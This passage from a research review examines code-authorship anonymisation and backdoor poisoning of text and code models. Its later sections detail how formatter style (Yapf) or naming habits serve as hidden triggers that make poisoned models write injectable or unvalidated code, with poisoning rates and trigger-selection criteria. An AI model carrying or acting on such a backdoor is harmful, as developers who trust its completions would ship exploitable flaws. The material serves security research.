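The last clue was the program's overall organisation, which only Tigress changes much. Imitation can rearrange statements locally but keeps this organisation.

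Horlboge and colleagues then removed the remaining clues from Tigress's output one at a time, testing the classifiers after each change. Accuracy in the adapted case fell to 7.1% for the forest and 5.8% for the network, which is close to guessing. But they needed access to the classifiers to do this, and someone who publishes code anonymously doesn't usually know how others will try to identify them.

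Causing a wrong attribution is also different from making an author anonymous. If a classifier is 45% confident in the wrong person and 40% confident in the right one, the right one is still an obvious suspect. Horlboge and colleagues therefore defined an uncertainty score. They take the true author and the *k* − 1 candidates whose confidence values are closest, and calculate

uncertainty = 1 − (highest confidence in this group − lowest confidence in this group).

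If a classifier's confidence values for four authors are 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, a group of three containing the first author has a score of 1 − (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.3. A score of 1 means that the classifier could not separate the true author from the others in the group. In the unadapted case with groups of five, normalisation had higher scores than imitation, even though the classifiers named the right author more often after normalisation. Normalisation makes everybody's programs more alike, while imitation pushes a program towards someone else's style.

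### Why no tool can hide every author

Horlboge and colleagues also prove that no tool can make every program anonymous to every possible classifier. In their definitions, a classifier takes a program and gives each candidate author a confidence value. An anonymiser rewrites a program without changing its behaviour. The result is *k*-anonymous if the true author is tied for the highest confidence with at least *k* − 1 other people, and universally *k*-anonymous if this is true for every possible classifier.

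The proof assumes that such an anonymiser exists and derives a contradiction. Take any two programs, *a* and *b*, by different people.

1. Suppose that *a* and *b* behave identically but *Y*(*a*) and *Y*(*b*) are different texts. Since the programs do the same thing, the difference can only come from their authors' styles. Somebody could build a classifier that looks for exactly this difference and names the right author. The programs would then not be anonymous, so *Y* has to turn *a* and *b* into the same text.
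2. Suppose instead that *a* and *b* behave differently. *Y* preserves behaviour, so *Y*(*a*) and *Y*(*b*) also behave differently and can't be the same text.

It follows that

*Y*(*a*) = *Y*(*b*) if and only if *a* and *b* behave identically.

Anyone could therefore check whether two programs are equivalent by running *Y* on both and comparing the results. But program equivalence is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer for every pair of programs, so *Y* cannot exist.

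To meet the theorem's standard, the anonymiser has to defeat even a classifier that somebody designs after seeing both outputs. A real investigator has to learn a person's style from other programs, so the theorem doesn't imply that real classifiers will succeed.

It also allows a tool to remove one type of feature completely. Reprinting code from its AST alone removes every difference in spacing, and numbering variables in order of appearance removes every difference in their names. But no tool can recognise every possible way of writing the same computation and reduce them all to one.

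### Habits that software can change automatically

*RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) identifies 23 style attributes of C, C++ and Java code that software can change without altering what a program does. It leaves out layout because formatters already change it easily. It also excludes features that software can't change safely and rare ones that would make programs needlessly complicated.

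| Level | Attributes | Examples of the choices |
|---|---|---|
| Single symbols | 5 | `myCount` or `my_count`; `arr[i]` or `*(arr+i)` |
| Statements | 14 | `i++` or `i+=1`; `cout` or `printf` |
| Blocks | 3 | `for` or `while`; `if` and `else` or `switch` |
| Whole functions | 1 | depth of nesting or length of functions |

Sixteen of the attributes have few possible values, such as the two kinds of loop, while the other seven, such as the names of temporary variables, have many. In Java contest code, the automatic rewrites most often involved naming, where programmers define variables, imported classes, and the size or nesting of functions. Li and colleagues infer that authors differ most in these habits.

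To hide an author, Li and colleagues' tool compares the author's habits with those of every other candidate and picks one candidate to imitate. It then rewrites every attribute on which the two people differ. Li and colleagues tested the tool on Abuhamad and colleagues' network and a code2vec classifier, using contest and GitHub code. The rewriting made the classifiers misattribute 43% to 95% of the files they had previously attributed correctly, depending on the classifier and dataset. It took about 1.5 seconds per program and didn't require access to the classifier.

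Imitating a particular person was harder. On C++ contest code, it worked for 43.9% of files against the word-based network and 36.8% against the code2vec classifier. Changing attributes at random was also less effective than deliberate hiding, by 12.7 points on average. Li and colleagues suggest that random changes leave the program closer to its author's style because the habits that software can't change remain.

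They then trained the classifiers to withstand these attacks. They added copies of each training program rewritten in other people's styles but still labelled with the real author's name, and they trained parts of the network on programs with smaller changes. For the word-based network and C++ contest code, the success rate of attacks that hid the author fell from 94.8% to 15.0%. The rewritten programs must have kept enough of their authors' habits for a better-trained classifier to use. But the training also lowered the code2vec classifier's accuracy on unaltered code from the same contest, from 84.8% to 67.6%.

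Language models not trained in attribution handle disguised code less well. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (Choi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could tell if the same person had written two C++ programs. Their accuracy reached about 89% on ordinary pairs but fell to between 53.5% and 65.5% when one of the programs had been automatically restyled. Warning the models about possible disguise raised the best result to 70%.

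Choi and colleagues describe this as a promising level of robustness, but guessing would be right half of the time. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o recognised 84 of 100 ordinary same-author pairs, but only 32 of 100 after restyling with the method of Quiring and colleagues. It did well on different-author pairs mainly because it answered "different" most of the time. Newer models might do better, but this experiment doesn't show that the two models tested could tell when disguised code was by the same author.

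People can also forge a style by hand. Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno studied forgeries by C and C++ programmers in *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style* (2018) and found that someone without special expertise could defeat an attribution classifier. Li and colleagues leave open whether a human forger would do better than their software, since that would depend on the programmer's skill.

### Rewriting by language models

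A language model might hide an author better than a fixed set of rules, because it can change names, syntax and organisation all at once. But the few available tests used old models, and none allows a direct comparison with Tigress.

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025) used GPT-4o to make 28 kinds of change to programs, such as renaming variables, replacing `for` with `while` and splitting off part of a function. They checked that each rewritten program still worked by submitting it to LeetCode, a site with automatically graded programming problems. They used a separate tool to check that GPT-4o had made the requested change. Many studies skip one or both of these checks.

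They tested the rewritten programs on seven code models that they had trained to identify authors and on an older code2vec classifier. The rewrites misled the older classifier 42.18% of the time. They misled the code models less often, except for Code Llama, the largest, which had been only partly retrained because of limited memory.

The most effective changes against the classifiers were removing comments or unused code, adding print statements, modifying functions and altering the control flow, all of which affect a relatively large part of the text. Removing comments hardly changes programming style, so part of the classifiers' apparent ability to recognize style came from text that a simple tool could delete.

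Dipongkor and colleagues also examined which parts of the code each model relied on. Some models relied mainly on one or two kinds of symbol, such as names or keywords, while others used many kinds about equally. The models that used more kinds were harder to mislead, because each rewrite changed only some of them. This helps explain why style survives so many separate changes.

Two of the models had learned during pre-training to treat a program and a renamed or reordered copy of it as equivalent. They were much less vulnerable to the same kinds of change than similar models without this training.

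In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) gave language models more freedom in how they disguised code. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long superseded by the time the paper appeared, to rewrite ten Java files. The models either chose a new style themselves, imitated a famous programmer, imitated an example, or translated the code into C++ and back. Pordanesh and Tan tried each approach with a single instruction and with a series of steps, which produced 160 rewritten files. They tested these files on a random forest that used 109 features and had been 95% accurate on ordinary code.

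GPT-3.5 misled the forest in 24% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. Success ranged from 15% for imitating an example to 35% for translating the code into C++ and back. Pordanesh and Tan could test 80 of the rewritten files in the projects they came from, and 46 compiled and passed the projects' tests. Eight of those 46 also misled the forest, so only 10% of the tested files were both disguised and usable.

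Newer models would probably break far fewer programs, but these results are a poor guide to how well such models would hide a programmer's identity. The experiment covered only ten files, and the forest had to identify each file's project, not its programmer. The researchers also didn't retrain the forest on rewritten code, although retraining had made a large difference in Horlboge and colleagues' work.

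### Style in compiled programs

Researchers disagree about how much style survives when a compiler turns source code into machine instructions. Compilation discards comments and layout, usually discards most names, and often rearranges the code to make it faster. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* states that compilation suppresses most stylistic traits, and suggests it as a stronger way to hide an author than formatting.

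In *On the Feasibility of Malware Authorship Attribution*, Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues (2017) agree that many identifying features are lost but cite three earlier papers in which some survived. Rosenblum and colleagues, who made the first attempt at automatic attribution, looked for short sequences of machine instructions and small patterns in the program's structure, then ranked these features by how closely they were associated with an author. Caliskan and colleagues later used a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs approximate source code from a compiled program, and extracted syntactic features from the reconstructed code.

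These positions are compatible because a compiler can remove most of the clues and still leave enough to distinguish between a limited number of candidates, especially if the investigator has compiled examples from each of them. But Alrabaee and colleagues point out that nobody had applied these earlier methods to real malware, which is the main reason for attributing compiled code.

### What each tool removes

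The table compares the tools by type of feature. "Kept" means a classifier could still use the feature, and "on request" means researchers told a language model to make that change. Some entries follow from how a tool works rather than from a separate experiment. A dash means none of the studies above isolates the effect. For example, Horlboge and colleagues removed layout and comments before testing the obfuscators.

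| Feature | Formatter | Renaming alone | Rule-based normalisation | Stunnix | Tigress | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | mostly removed | kept | mostly removed | – | – | – |
| Comments | kept | kept | – | – | – | removed on request |
| Names (lexical) | kept | removed | removed | removed | removed | changed on request |
| Text in strings (lexical) | kept | kept | kept | encoded but recognisable | traces of length | – |
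| Library calls and included files (lexical) | kept | kept | kept | kept | partly kept | – |
| Loops, conditions and operators (syntactic) | kept | kept | partly removed | kept | mostly removed | changed on request |
| Overall organisation (syntactic) | kept | kept | kept | kept | mostly removed | partly changed on request |

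## Can a code model be trained to react to a formatter's style?

Other researchers used style as a trigger in models that process English before Tran and colleagues tried it in code. The earlier work shows which styles make good triggers and how misleading a success rate can be.

### Writing style as a trigger in text models

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, planted backdoors in classifiers that judged film reviews, detected hate speech or sorted news by topic. They used a language model to rewrite some of the training sentences in the style of the Bible, Shakespeare, Romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets, then gave those sentences the label the attacker wanted. In the main tests, the poisoned classifiers gave this label to 90% to 98% of rewritten sentences. Triggers made of inserted words or sentences worked more than 99% of the time. Qi and colleagues suggest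 that style is harder to learn because it is more abstract.

Style triggers were also much harder to remove. A defence that deletes out-of-place words lowered the attack's success rate by an average of 67 percentage points when the trigger was inserted words and 45 when it was an inserted sentence, but by less than one point when it was a style.

The most recognisable style made the best trigger. Qi and colleagues trained the classifier BERT to tell film reviews rewritten in different styles from the originals. It was right 94.7% of the time for the Bible style and 78.4% for the tweet style. As triggers, the Bible style succeeded 94.7% of the time and the tweet style 72.3%.

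In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested linguistic style as a backdoor trigger on five model architectures and three security-related tasks. They paraphrased each sentence separately, so the poisoned sentences shared almost no words or phrases that a defence could search for.

But a high success rate doesn't show that the backdoor caused the result. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, gave rewritten sentences to classifiers that nobody had poisoned. These clean classifiers already chose the attacker's label for 79% to 91% of the sentences. Shen and colleagues therefore propose measuring the difference between the two models on the same triggered inputs:

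attack success rate difference = | success rate of poisoned model − success rate of clean model |.

Film reviews rewritten in the Bible style triggered the poisoned BERT model 94.7% of the time and caused errors in the clean one 80.0% of the time, a gap of 14.7 points. For hate speech rewritten as poetry, the gap is only 1.5 points. For an inserted word, it is more than 90 points, because the word triggered the poisoned BERT every time and caused errors in the clean one less than 10% of the time.

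Shen and colleagues give two reasons for the clean classifiers' mistakes. Some rewritten sentences were unlike anything in the training data, and others had changed meaning, which made the attacker's label correct. In the hate-speech task, that label was "clean", and rewriting an insult as a poem may well remove the insult.

Large language models write free text instead of choosing from a few labels, so they are much less likely to produce the attacker's output by accident. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested style triggers on seven such models, all now several generations old. In the text-generation tests, the attacker wanted the model to add a sentence promoting a website to an otherwise normal reply. The triggers included the styles of the Bible, poetry and Shakespeare, as well as informal, legal and step-by-step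 writing.

With ordinary poisoned fine-tuning, the six styles worked as triggers between 58% and 92% of the time on Mistral. On Llama 3.1, five of the six worked 11% of the time or less, although an inserted nonsense word worked 98.5% of the time. So a model that easily learns a fixed word may still fail to learn a style from the same kind of training. After Wei and colleagues changed the training objective, the success rate on Llama 3.1 rose to between 63% and 96%.

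With some trigger styles, ordinary text can also set off the backdoor. When Wei and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on customer-support tickets, the Bible style worked at least 97% of the time and misfired on at most 2.5% of ordinary tickets. With Llama 3.1, the legal style misfired on 73.5% of ordinary tickets. Many support tickets are formal and precise, which may be why the model confused them with legal writing.

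An attacker therefore has a reason to choose an unusual style, but *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) points out that unusual styles are also easier to spot. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) tries to make the trigger harder to spot by using a single subtle attribute instead of a whole style.

### From sentences to code

Tran and colleagues took their idea from this research but could not use the same method. A paraphrased sentence can lose some meaning and still read normally, but a small mistake in rewritten code can stop it from running. Formatters avoid this problem, and their styles differ. Black and Yapf, for example, typically break up a long function call in different ways.

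```python
# Black
result = send_invitation(
    recipient_address, meeting_title, meeting_location, start_time, organiser_name
)

# Yapf
result = send_invitation(recipient_address, meeting_title, meeting_location,
                         start_time, organiser_name)
```

Both versions have the same AST. This also addresses one of Shen and colleagues' objections, because a formatter can't turn a harmless request into one that calls for vulnerable code.

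Tran and colleagues describe a passive attacker, who never touches the developer's prompt. In their example, Eve publishes a poisoned model, and Alice downloads it. Alice is writing a web application, and a plug-in formats her code with Yapf. When she asks the model to complete the function that handles a sign-up form, the Yapf style of the surrounding code triggers the model to write a function that doesn't check its input properly. Eve can later exploit this flaw.

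The attacker wants two things at once, which Tran and colleagues express as a sum of two probabilities. In slightly simplified notation, the attacker looks for a model *F* that maximises

P[ d(F(x)) = 1 | x is in style s ] + P[ d(F(x)) = 0 | x is not in style s ].

Here *x* is a prompt containing the developer's code, *s* is the trigger style, and *d* is 1 if the model's completion has the chosen vulnerability and 0 if it doesn't. The first term rewards vulnerable code when the trigger is present, and the second rewards code without the vulnerability when the trigger is absent.

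A model that ignores style has the same probability *p* of writing vulnerable code with or without the trigger style, so its score is *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1. A perfect backdoor scores 2. Subtracting 1 from the score gives the gap between the two vulnerability rates, which is more informative than the attack success rate alone. The second term covers code in every style other than the trigger, including other formatters' styles.

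### Do untouched models notice style?

Tran and colleagues first checked whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, their main model, followed the style of its prompt without special training. They took 1,000 real scripts, formatted them in each of five Python styles, removed one function from each script and asked the model to write the missing function. They then reformatted the model's answer in each style and counted the edits. If the model had followed a prompt in Black style, for instance, running Black on its answer would have changed very little.

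The untouched model hardly followed the prompt's style. For prompts in the style of PEP 8, Python's official style guide, its answers needed about 14 edits on average to match Black's style, and about the same for Google's and Facebook's. Tran and colleagues then trained the model on about 100,000 scripts, roughly 20,000 in each style. After training, its answers to prompts in Black style needed about seven edits to match Black, fewer than for any other style. Yapf was the most distinctive of the five styles, since answers to Yapf prompts were close to Yapf style and far from the rest.

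This experiment measured only whether the model copied the layout of its prompt, so layout may have affected the model in other ways. *The Stylistic Blind Spot* reports that differences in coding style make language models' performance on programming tasks unstable. GPT-4 also recognised many authors when Choi and colleagues asked it to. A model may therefore be able to detect style but not need that information to complete code.

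The model could learn most of the connection between style and vulnerability from the poisoned examples alone. Tran and colleagues normally trained it on the five styles first and then on the poisoned examples. When they skipped the first stage, success on real-world scripts fell by no more than about six points for four of the five vulnerabilities, and not at all for one of those four. For SQL injection, it fell from 35.3% to 21.1%. The model also misfired slightly more often on unformatted code.

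### How often the backdoor worked

Tran and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five common vulnerabilities. Improper input validation means that a program accepts data it should reject. Path traversal lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. In command injection, a user's input runs as an operating-system command, and in SQL injection, the input changes a database query. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put code into a web page that other people visit.

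The researchers added each completed function to its script and scanned the result with CodeQL, a tool that looks for vulnerabilities without running the program. The success rate is the share of completions that CodeQL flagged. They also used CodeQL to select the vulnerable training examples, so the models may have learned patterns that this tool recognises especially well. The scans don't show how often someone could exploit the code.

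The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with Yapf as the trigger. The first four columns of figures are based on 170 to 618 real-world scripts per vulnerability, chosen because they could plausibly contain it. The last column is based on 1,000 randomly chosen scripts.

| Vulnerability | Poisoned model, Yapf prompts | Poisoned model, unformatted prompts | Untouched model, Yapf prompts | Model trained on a fixed phrase, phrase present | Poisoned model, Yapf prompts, random scripts |
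|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | 90.9% | 5.8% | 3.4% | 90.5% | 46.8% |
| Path traversal | 64.8% | 5.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 29.8% |
| Command injection | 80.9% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 46.3% | 30.8% |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2% | 9.5% | 0.3% | 95.2% | 83.2% |
| SQL injection | 35.3% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

For input validation, the gap between formatted and unformatted prompts is 85.1 points. Shen and colleagues instead measure the difference from the untouched model, which is 87.5 points. The untouched model rarely wrote vulnerable code for any of these prompts, so nearly all the effect came from poisoning. This is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than most early results for text classifiers.

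SQL injection was the weakest case. Even on 800 test scripts that a language model had generated in the same way as the training data, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code for 67.2% of Yapf prompts and 25.3% of unformatted ones. Safety training is not a convincing explanation. Tran and colleagues suggest that it made Qwen resist the attack, but the same attack succeeded slightly more often, at 71.7%, on Llama 3.3, which they describe as heavily trained for safety.

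Results were also weaker on random scripts, partly because many functions offer no opportunity for a given vulnerability. A function that averages a list of numbers, for example, has no database query to corrupt. The 83.2% for cross-site scripting may therefore be a problem for the attacker. Most Python scripts don't build web pages, so the model was probably adding web code where it didn't belong, and a developer might well notice. Tran and colleagues don't report how often the triggered completions did what the surrounding code needed.

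For comparison, the researchers trained another model to react to a fixed phrase, as in *Sleeper Agents*. On the selected real-world scripts, the phrase worked about as well as style for input validation and cross-site scripting but much worse for the other three vulnerabilities. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that a style runs through the whole script, so the model has many chances to detect it.

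That explanation is plausible, but the result is the opposite of what Qi and colleagues found for text, where inserted words worked slightly better than style. The phrase-trained model may not have learned its trigger properly. An exact phrase should be easy for a model to detect, yet on generated scripts without the phrase, this model wrote code with command injection 39.1% of the time, compared with 18.1% for the untouched model. Tran and colleagues give little detail about how they trained it, so the comparison doesn't establish that style is generally a stronger trigger than a phrase.

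### Other models and ordinary performance

The attack also worked on three other models. The table gives average vulnerability rates across the five classes on generated scripts, calculated from Tran and colleagues' detailed results.

| Model | Parameters | Yapf prompts | Unformatted prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5 | 7 billion | 86.5% | 16.1% | 70.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 14 billion | 64.5% | 15.9% | 48.6 points |
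| Qwen2.5-Coder | 32 billion | 87.4% | 16.7% | 70.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 87.9% | 14.4% | 73.5 points |

The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest. In Tran and colleagues' detailed results, DeepSeek was the most resistant. Those results contradict their statements that Llama was harder to poison and that DeepSeek's average gap was 62.4 points.

The abstract mentions a drop of less than 5% in the model's ordinary coding ability, which also understates the harm from poisoning. HumanEval and MBPP are sets of short programming problems, usually scored by the share a model solves at the first attempt. The untouched Qwen model scored 85.4% on HumanEval and 90.5% on MBPP. The poisoned versions scored between 73.8% and 82.9% on HumanEval and between 80.7% and 84.4% on MBPP. The losses range from 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points and average 6.8.

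A developer who compared the poisoned model with the original on these tests might notice a drop that large. Some of the drop may be unrelated to the backdoor, since fine-tuning on narrow data can harm a model's other abilities. Tran and colleagues don't report scores for a model fine-tuned the same way on clean examples, a comparison that would separate the two effects.

### Why Yapf made the best trigger

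Tran and colleagues also used each of the other four styles as a trigger. The table shows the percentage-point gap between triggered and unformatted prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on generated scripts.

| Trigger style | Input validation | Path traversal | Command injection | Cross-site scripting | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 79.5 | 71.5 | 36.2 | 44.7 | 26.2 |
| Google | 79.7 | 71.0 | 29.8 | 52.2 | 24.1 |
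| Facebook | 82.5 | 72.2 | 31.8 | 52.4 | 24.1 |
| PEP 8 | 79.5 | 70.8 | 31.9 | 50.3 | 21.0 |
| Yapf | 91.7 | 74.8 | 68.6 | 76.4 | 41.9 |

All five formatters worked as triggers, and Yapf had the largest gap in every column. Tran and colleagues attribute this to Yapf's distinctive style. Qi and colleagues similarly found that the most recognisable text style made the best trigger.

For command injection and cross-site scripting, most of Yapf's advantage over Black came from the model writing vulnerable code less often when the trigger was absent. On command injection, the model with the Black trigger wrote vulnerable code for 84.6% of Black prompts, not far below the 93.0% for Yapf. But it also did so for 48.4% of unformatted prompts, compared with 24.4% for the model with the Yapf trigger and 18.1% for the untouched model.

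Many of these misfires may have occurred because a language model wrote the test scripts. Language models often produce tidy code that already resembles PEP 8 or Black, so many of the "unformatted" prompts may have partly contained the trigger. The effect might be different on code written by people, but Tran and colleagues compared the five styles only on generated scripts.

### Would another formatter set it off?

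All the comparison prompts in these tests were unformatted. Tran and colleagues do not report testing a model trained to react to Yapf on code in the style of Black, Google, Facebook or PEP 8. Their results therefore show that the model distinguishes Yapf-formatted code from unformatted code, but not that it distinguishes Yapf from other formatters.

A model could do well on these tests by reacting to any consistently formatted code. The poisoned training data would have allowed this, since it contrasted code in the trigger style with code in no particular style. The backdoor also still fired on most prompts after the researchers varied the layout by changing several of Yapf's settings.

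Other evidence suggests that the trigger was more specific. The first stage of training taught the model to tell the five styles apart. The poisoned model also wrote vulnerable code for fewer than 10% of the real-world comparison scripts, even though some of the original programmers had presumably used a formatter on them. The researchers hadn't formatted these scripts themselves, and nobody counted how many were already in Black's style or another formatter's, so this result is weak evidence.

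The uncertainty affects who would be at risk. People who use Black are safe if only Yapf's style triggers the backdoor, but many more developers are exposed if any formatter's style does. Tran and colleagues had already trained a model for each of the five styles, so they could settle the question by testing every model on prompts in all five.

### How much control the attacker needed

The attacker in these experiments controlled the whole fine-tuning process. Each model's poisoned dataset had 13,638 to 32,706 training examples, depending on the vulnerability, and about half of them (roughly 6,800 to 16,400) were poisoned. This was in addition to the 100,000 scripts for learning styles. Wang and colleagues and Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples for their inserted-text triggers. Tran and colleagues don't report the minimum number needed for a style trigger.

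A preliminary test by Tran and colleagues suggests that an attacker with less control might fail. They combined the poisoned dataset with the 100,000 style-learning scripts and trained the 7-billion-parameter model on everything at once. Poisoned examples made up roughly 8% to 12% of the data, and the model wrote vulnerable code no more often than the untouched one. They attribute this to the low share of poisoned examples.

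However, the two models' vulnerability rates were almost identical in every test, often to the last decimal place. This is surprising after so much training, and may mean that the training had little effect at all. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that style triggers need a high poisoning rate, and it doesn't show whether an outsider could plant one through public code.

Vulnerable code from public repositories was also a poor source of training data. Tran and colleagues scanned six million public scripts and found too few with command injection to train on. Fine-tuning on the public examples of input validation flaws raised the model's vulnerability rate only to 38.2%. They therefore used a language model to generate about 119,000 scripts.

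Two details of the design make the attacker less passive than the term suggests. The attacker publishes prompt templates along with the model, and Tran and colleagues don't report whether the backdoor works with someone else's template. The poisoned model also writes a sentence about the prompt's style before the code. The developer's editor is supposed to hide this sentence, but anyone reading the raw output would see it.

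Tran and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could study a developer's public repositories and use that developer's style as the trigger, but they didn't test this. They used whole formatter styles as triggers, and these are the same for everyone who uses the same tool and settings. A trigger aimed at one Yapf user would have to rely mainly on habits the formatter doesn't change, such as naming and syntax.

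## Can habits of naming and syntax act as triggers?

Tran and colleagues built their triggers from formatter styles, which consist mostly of layout. Ye and colleagues tested habits that formatters normally don't change, such as how a programmer names variables or writes a loop. Small code models learned many of these habits as triggers, but a habit that worked almost every time in one task could fail almost completely in another.

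### Replacing code instead of adding it

The attacker in Ye and colleagues' work replaces a common construct with a rarer one that does the same thing, rather than adding dead code or altering names. Ye and colleagues call this a semantically equivalent transformation. For example, a C programmer can write the same loop in more than one way.

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)          /* common */
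for (int i = 0; i < n; i = i + 1)    /* rarer  */
```

Both loops run the same number of times, and clang-format would leave the difference in place.

Ye and colleagues list 25 such patterns in nine types. One type covers naming conventions, such as `myName` or `my_name`. The others cover where programmers define variables, when they initialize them, and how they write assignments, increments, loops and arrays. Many of these habits also appear in RoPGen, the authorship tool. Patterns of the same type are interchangeable, so software can parse a program and rewrite every construct of that type in the chosen form.

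To make each poisoned training example, the attacker rewrites an ordinary program in this way and pairs it with the output they want. In defect detection, for example, a model classifies C functions as flawed or sound, and a poisoned example might label a flawed function as sound. Someone who later wants a flawed function to pass the check can write it in the trigger style.

### How quickly a model learns a trigger

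An attacker would like to know in advance which patterns a model will learn. Ye and colleagues propose two criteria. The pattern should be rare in ordinary code, so that clean examples don't weaken its link with the attacker's output. The model should also learn it quickly, which they measure with a score called trigger sensitivity. They poison some training data with a trigger *t* and record the average loss on the poisoned examples after each epoch, or full pass through the training data. The score is

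TS(t, k) = (L₁ − Lₖ) / L₁,

where L₁ is the average loss after the first epoch and Lₖ is the average loss after epoch *k*, usually the second or third. If the loss is 0.60 after the first epoch and 0.15 after the third, the score is (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75. If the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.50, the score is −1.5.

Ye and colleagues suggest that models learn a rare pattern quickly because of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in more challenging conditions. Finding flaws in C code is hard. In Ye and colleagues' tests, an unpoisoned model was right only 63.6% of the time, on a dataset where always answering "flawed" would be right about 54% of the time. Checking whether names begin with an underscore is much easier, and may be all a model needs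 to get the poisoned examples right.

Earlier work on image classifiers also links fast learning to strong backdoors, though a backdoor can work without it. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine attacks and found that in every case, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. It fell faster for stronger attacks. *BackdoorBench* (2024) reports the same pattern in most cases. But with BadNets, which adds a small patch of pixels to an image, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, and the backdoor still worked well at the end of training.

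Shortcut learning is still a hypothesis for code. Ye and colleagues measured loss and success, but those measurements don't show which parts of a program the poisoned models relied on.

### How often the triggers worked

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned three models: CodeBERT (125 million parameters), CodeT5 (220 million) and StarCoder (3 billion). The five tasks were defect detection, clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of Java code do the same thing), translating Java into C#, repairing faulty Java functions and summarising code in English.

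The table shows attack success rates for CodeBERT on four of the tasks. The number of poisoned examples is an estimate based on each dataset's size and its 80% training split.

| Task | Poisoned examples at a 1% rate | Style triggers, 1% | Style triggers, 5% | Style triggers, 10% | Dead code, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | about 13,900 | 93.7% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Defect detection | about 220 | 70.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% | 99.8% |
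| Translation | about 90 | 78.3% | 96.2% | 97.2% | 90.6% |
| Repair | about 470 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 98.7% | 100% |

At a 5% poisoning rate, style triggers worked more than 93% of the time on all four tasks. At 1%, they were less reliable than dead-code triggers, especially in defect detection. Performance on clean inputs fell by at most about 1.2 points on any task, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the poisoning from ordinary test scores.

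For summarisation, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training data in four programming languages. They tested one trigger with a single pattern and one that combined two. Success ranged from about 90% in JavaScript to 99% in Java. On the first four tasks, attacks on the two larger models at a 10% poisoning rate succeeded 92% to 99.9% of the time for CodeT5 and 93% to 98% for StarCoder. StarCoder's size gave it no clear protection. But nearly every attack succeeded with so much poisoned data, so these tests don't show whether a larger model needs more or fewer poisoned examples.

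The style patterns in the table work better for an attacker than typical ones would, because Ye and colleagues first selected patterns that were rare and scored well for learnability. The 70.5% for defect detection matches the average of five patterns whose individual success rates ranged from 26% to 97%. A separate experiment at the same poisoning rate tested 13 style patterns for each task, including ones that the selection would reject. Success rates averaged 65% in clone detection and 47% in defect detection. An attacker who can run trials first would discard the weaker patterns, but someone who picked a habit because it looked distinctive might well choose one that doesn't work.

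Combining two habits made the trigger work more often when few examples were poisoned. In defect detection at a 1% poisoning rate, three ways of writing an increment worked 9% of the time on average, and an unusual form of loop worked 32% of the time. Pairing each increment form with the loop raised the average to 66%, although figures elsewhere in the paper average 57% for the same pairs. At a 10% poisoning rate, the single habits and the pairs all averaged about 90%. This is relevant to personal style, which combines many habits, but Ye and colleagues didn't use any real programmer's combination as a trigger.

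### The same habit in different tasks

Ye and colleagues tested the learnability score by comparing it with the success rates of 15 triggers per task: the 13 style patterns, dead code and a fragment added to names. The correlation was 0.84 in clone detection and 0.79 in defect detection, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Without dead code and the name fragment, which aren't style triggers, the correlations are still about 0.80 and 0.81.

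These correlations are strong but imprecise, because they are based on 15 triggers. The 95% confidence interval for defect detection runs from 0.47 to 0.93. Some correlation is also expected, because a model with a low loss on poisoned examples already tends to give the attacker's output for them.

The individual results show how much the task matters.

| Habit | Defect detection: score | Defect detection: success | Clone detection: score | Clone detection: success |
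|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names that start with an underscore | 0.32 | 97% | −1.92 | 2% |
| `i = i + 1` for increments | 0.04 | 29% | 0.98 | 99% |
| Defining each variable where it is first used | 0.05 | 30% | 0.72 | 0% |

The leading underscore was the most successful style trigger in defect detection and one of the least successful in clone detection. The increment showed the opposite pattern. Both triggers' learnability scores also differed between the tasks, so the score reflects how a particular model learns a pattern in a particular dataset. An attacker couldn't measure it on one task and rely on it for others.

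Scores also aren't comparable across tasks. In defect detection, a pattern that scored 0.32 succeeded 97% of the time, while a pattern that scored 0.72 in clone detection never succeeded. Even within defect detection, two patterns that both scored 0.11 succeeded 85% and 26% of the time.

This is partly because the score measures how far the loss fell, not how low it ended up. A loss that falls from 3.0 to 0.84 gives a score of 0.72, but at a loss of 0.84 the model gives the attacker's answer a probability of only about 43%. In a task with two possible answers, it would still tend to choose the other one. The score also uses the training examples, which a model can memorise without learning the pattern they share. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened in some of their longer training runs, where success on new inputs fell as training continued.

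Either problem could explain why the third habit in the table scored well but never worked in clone detection. Many programmers define variables at first use, so the habit would also have been a weak signal. Ye and colleagues don't investigate the failure.

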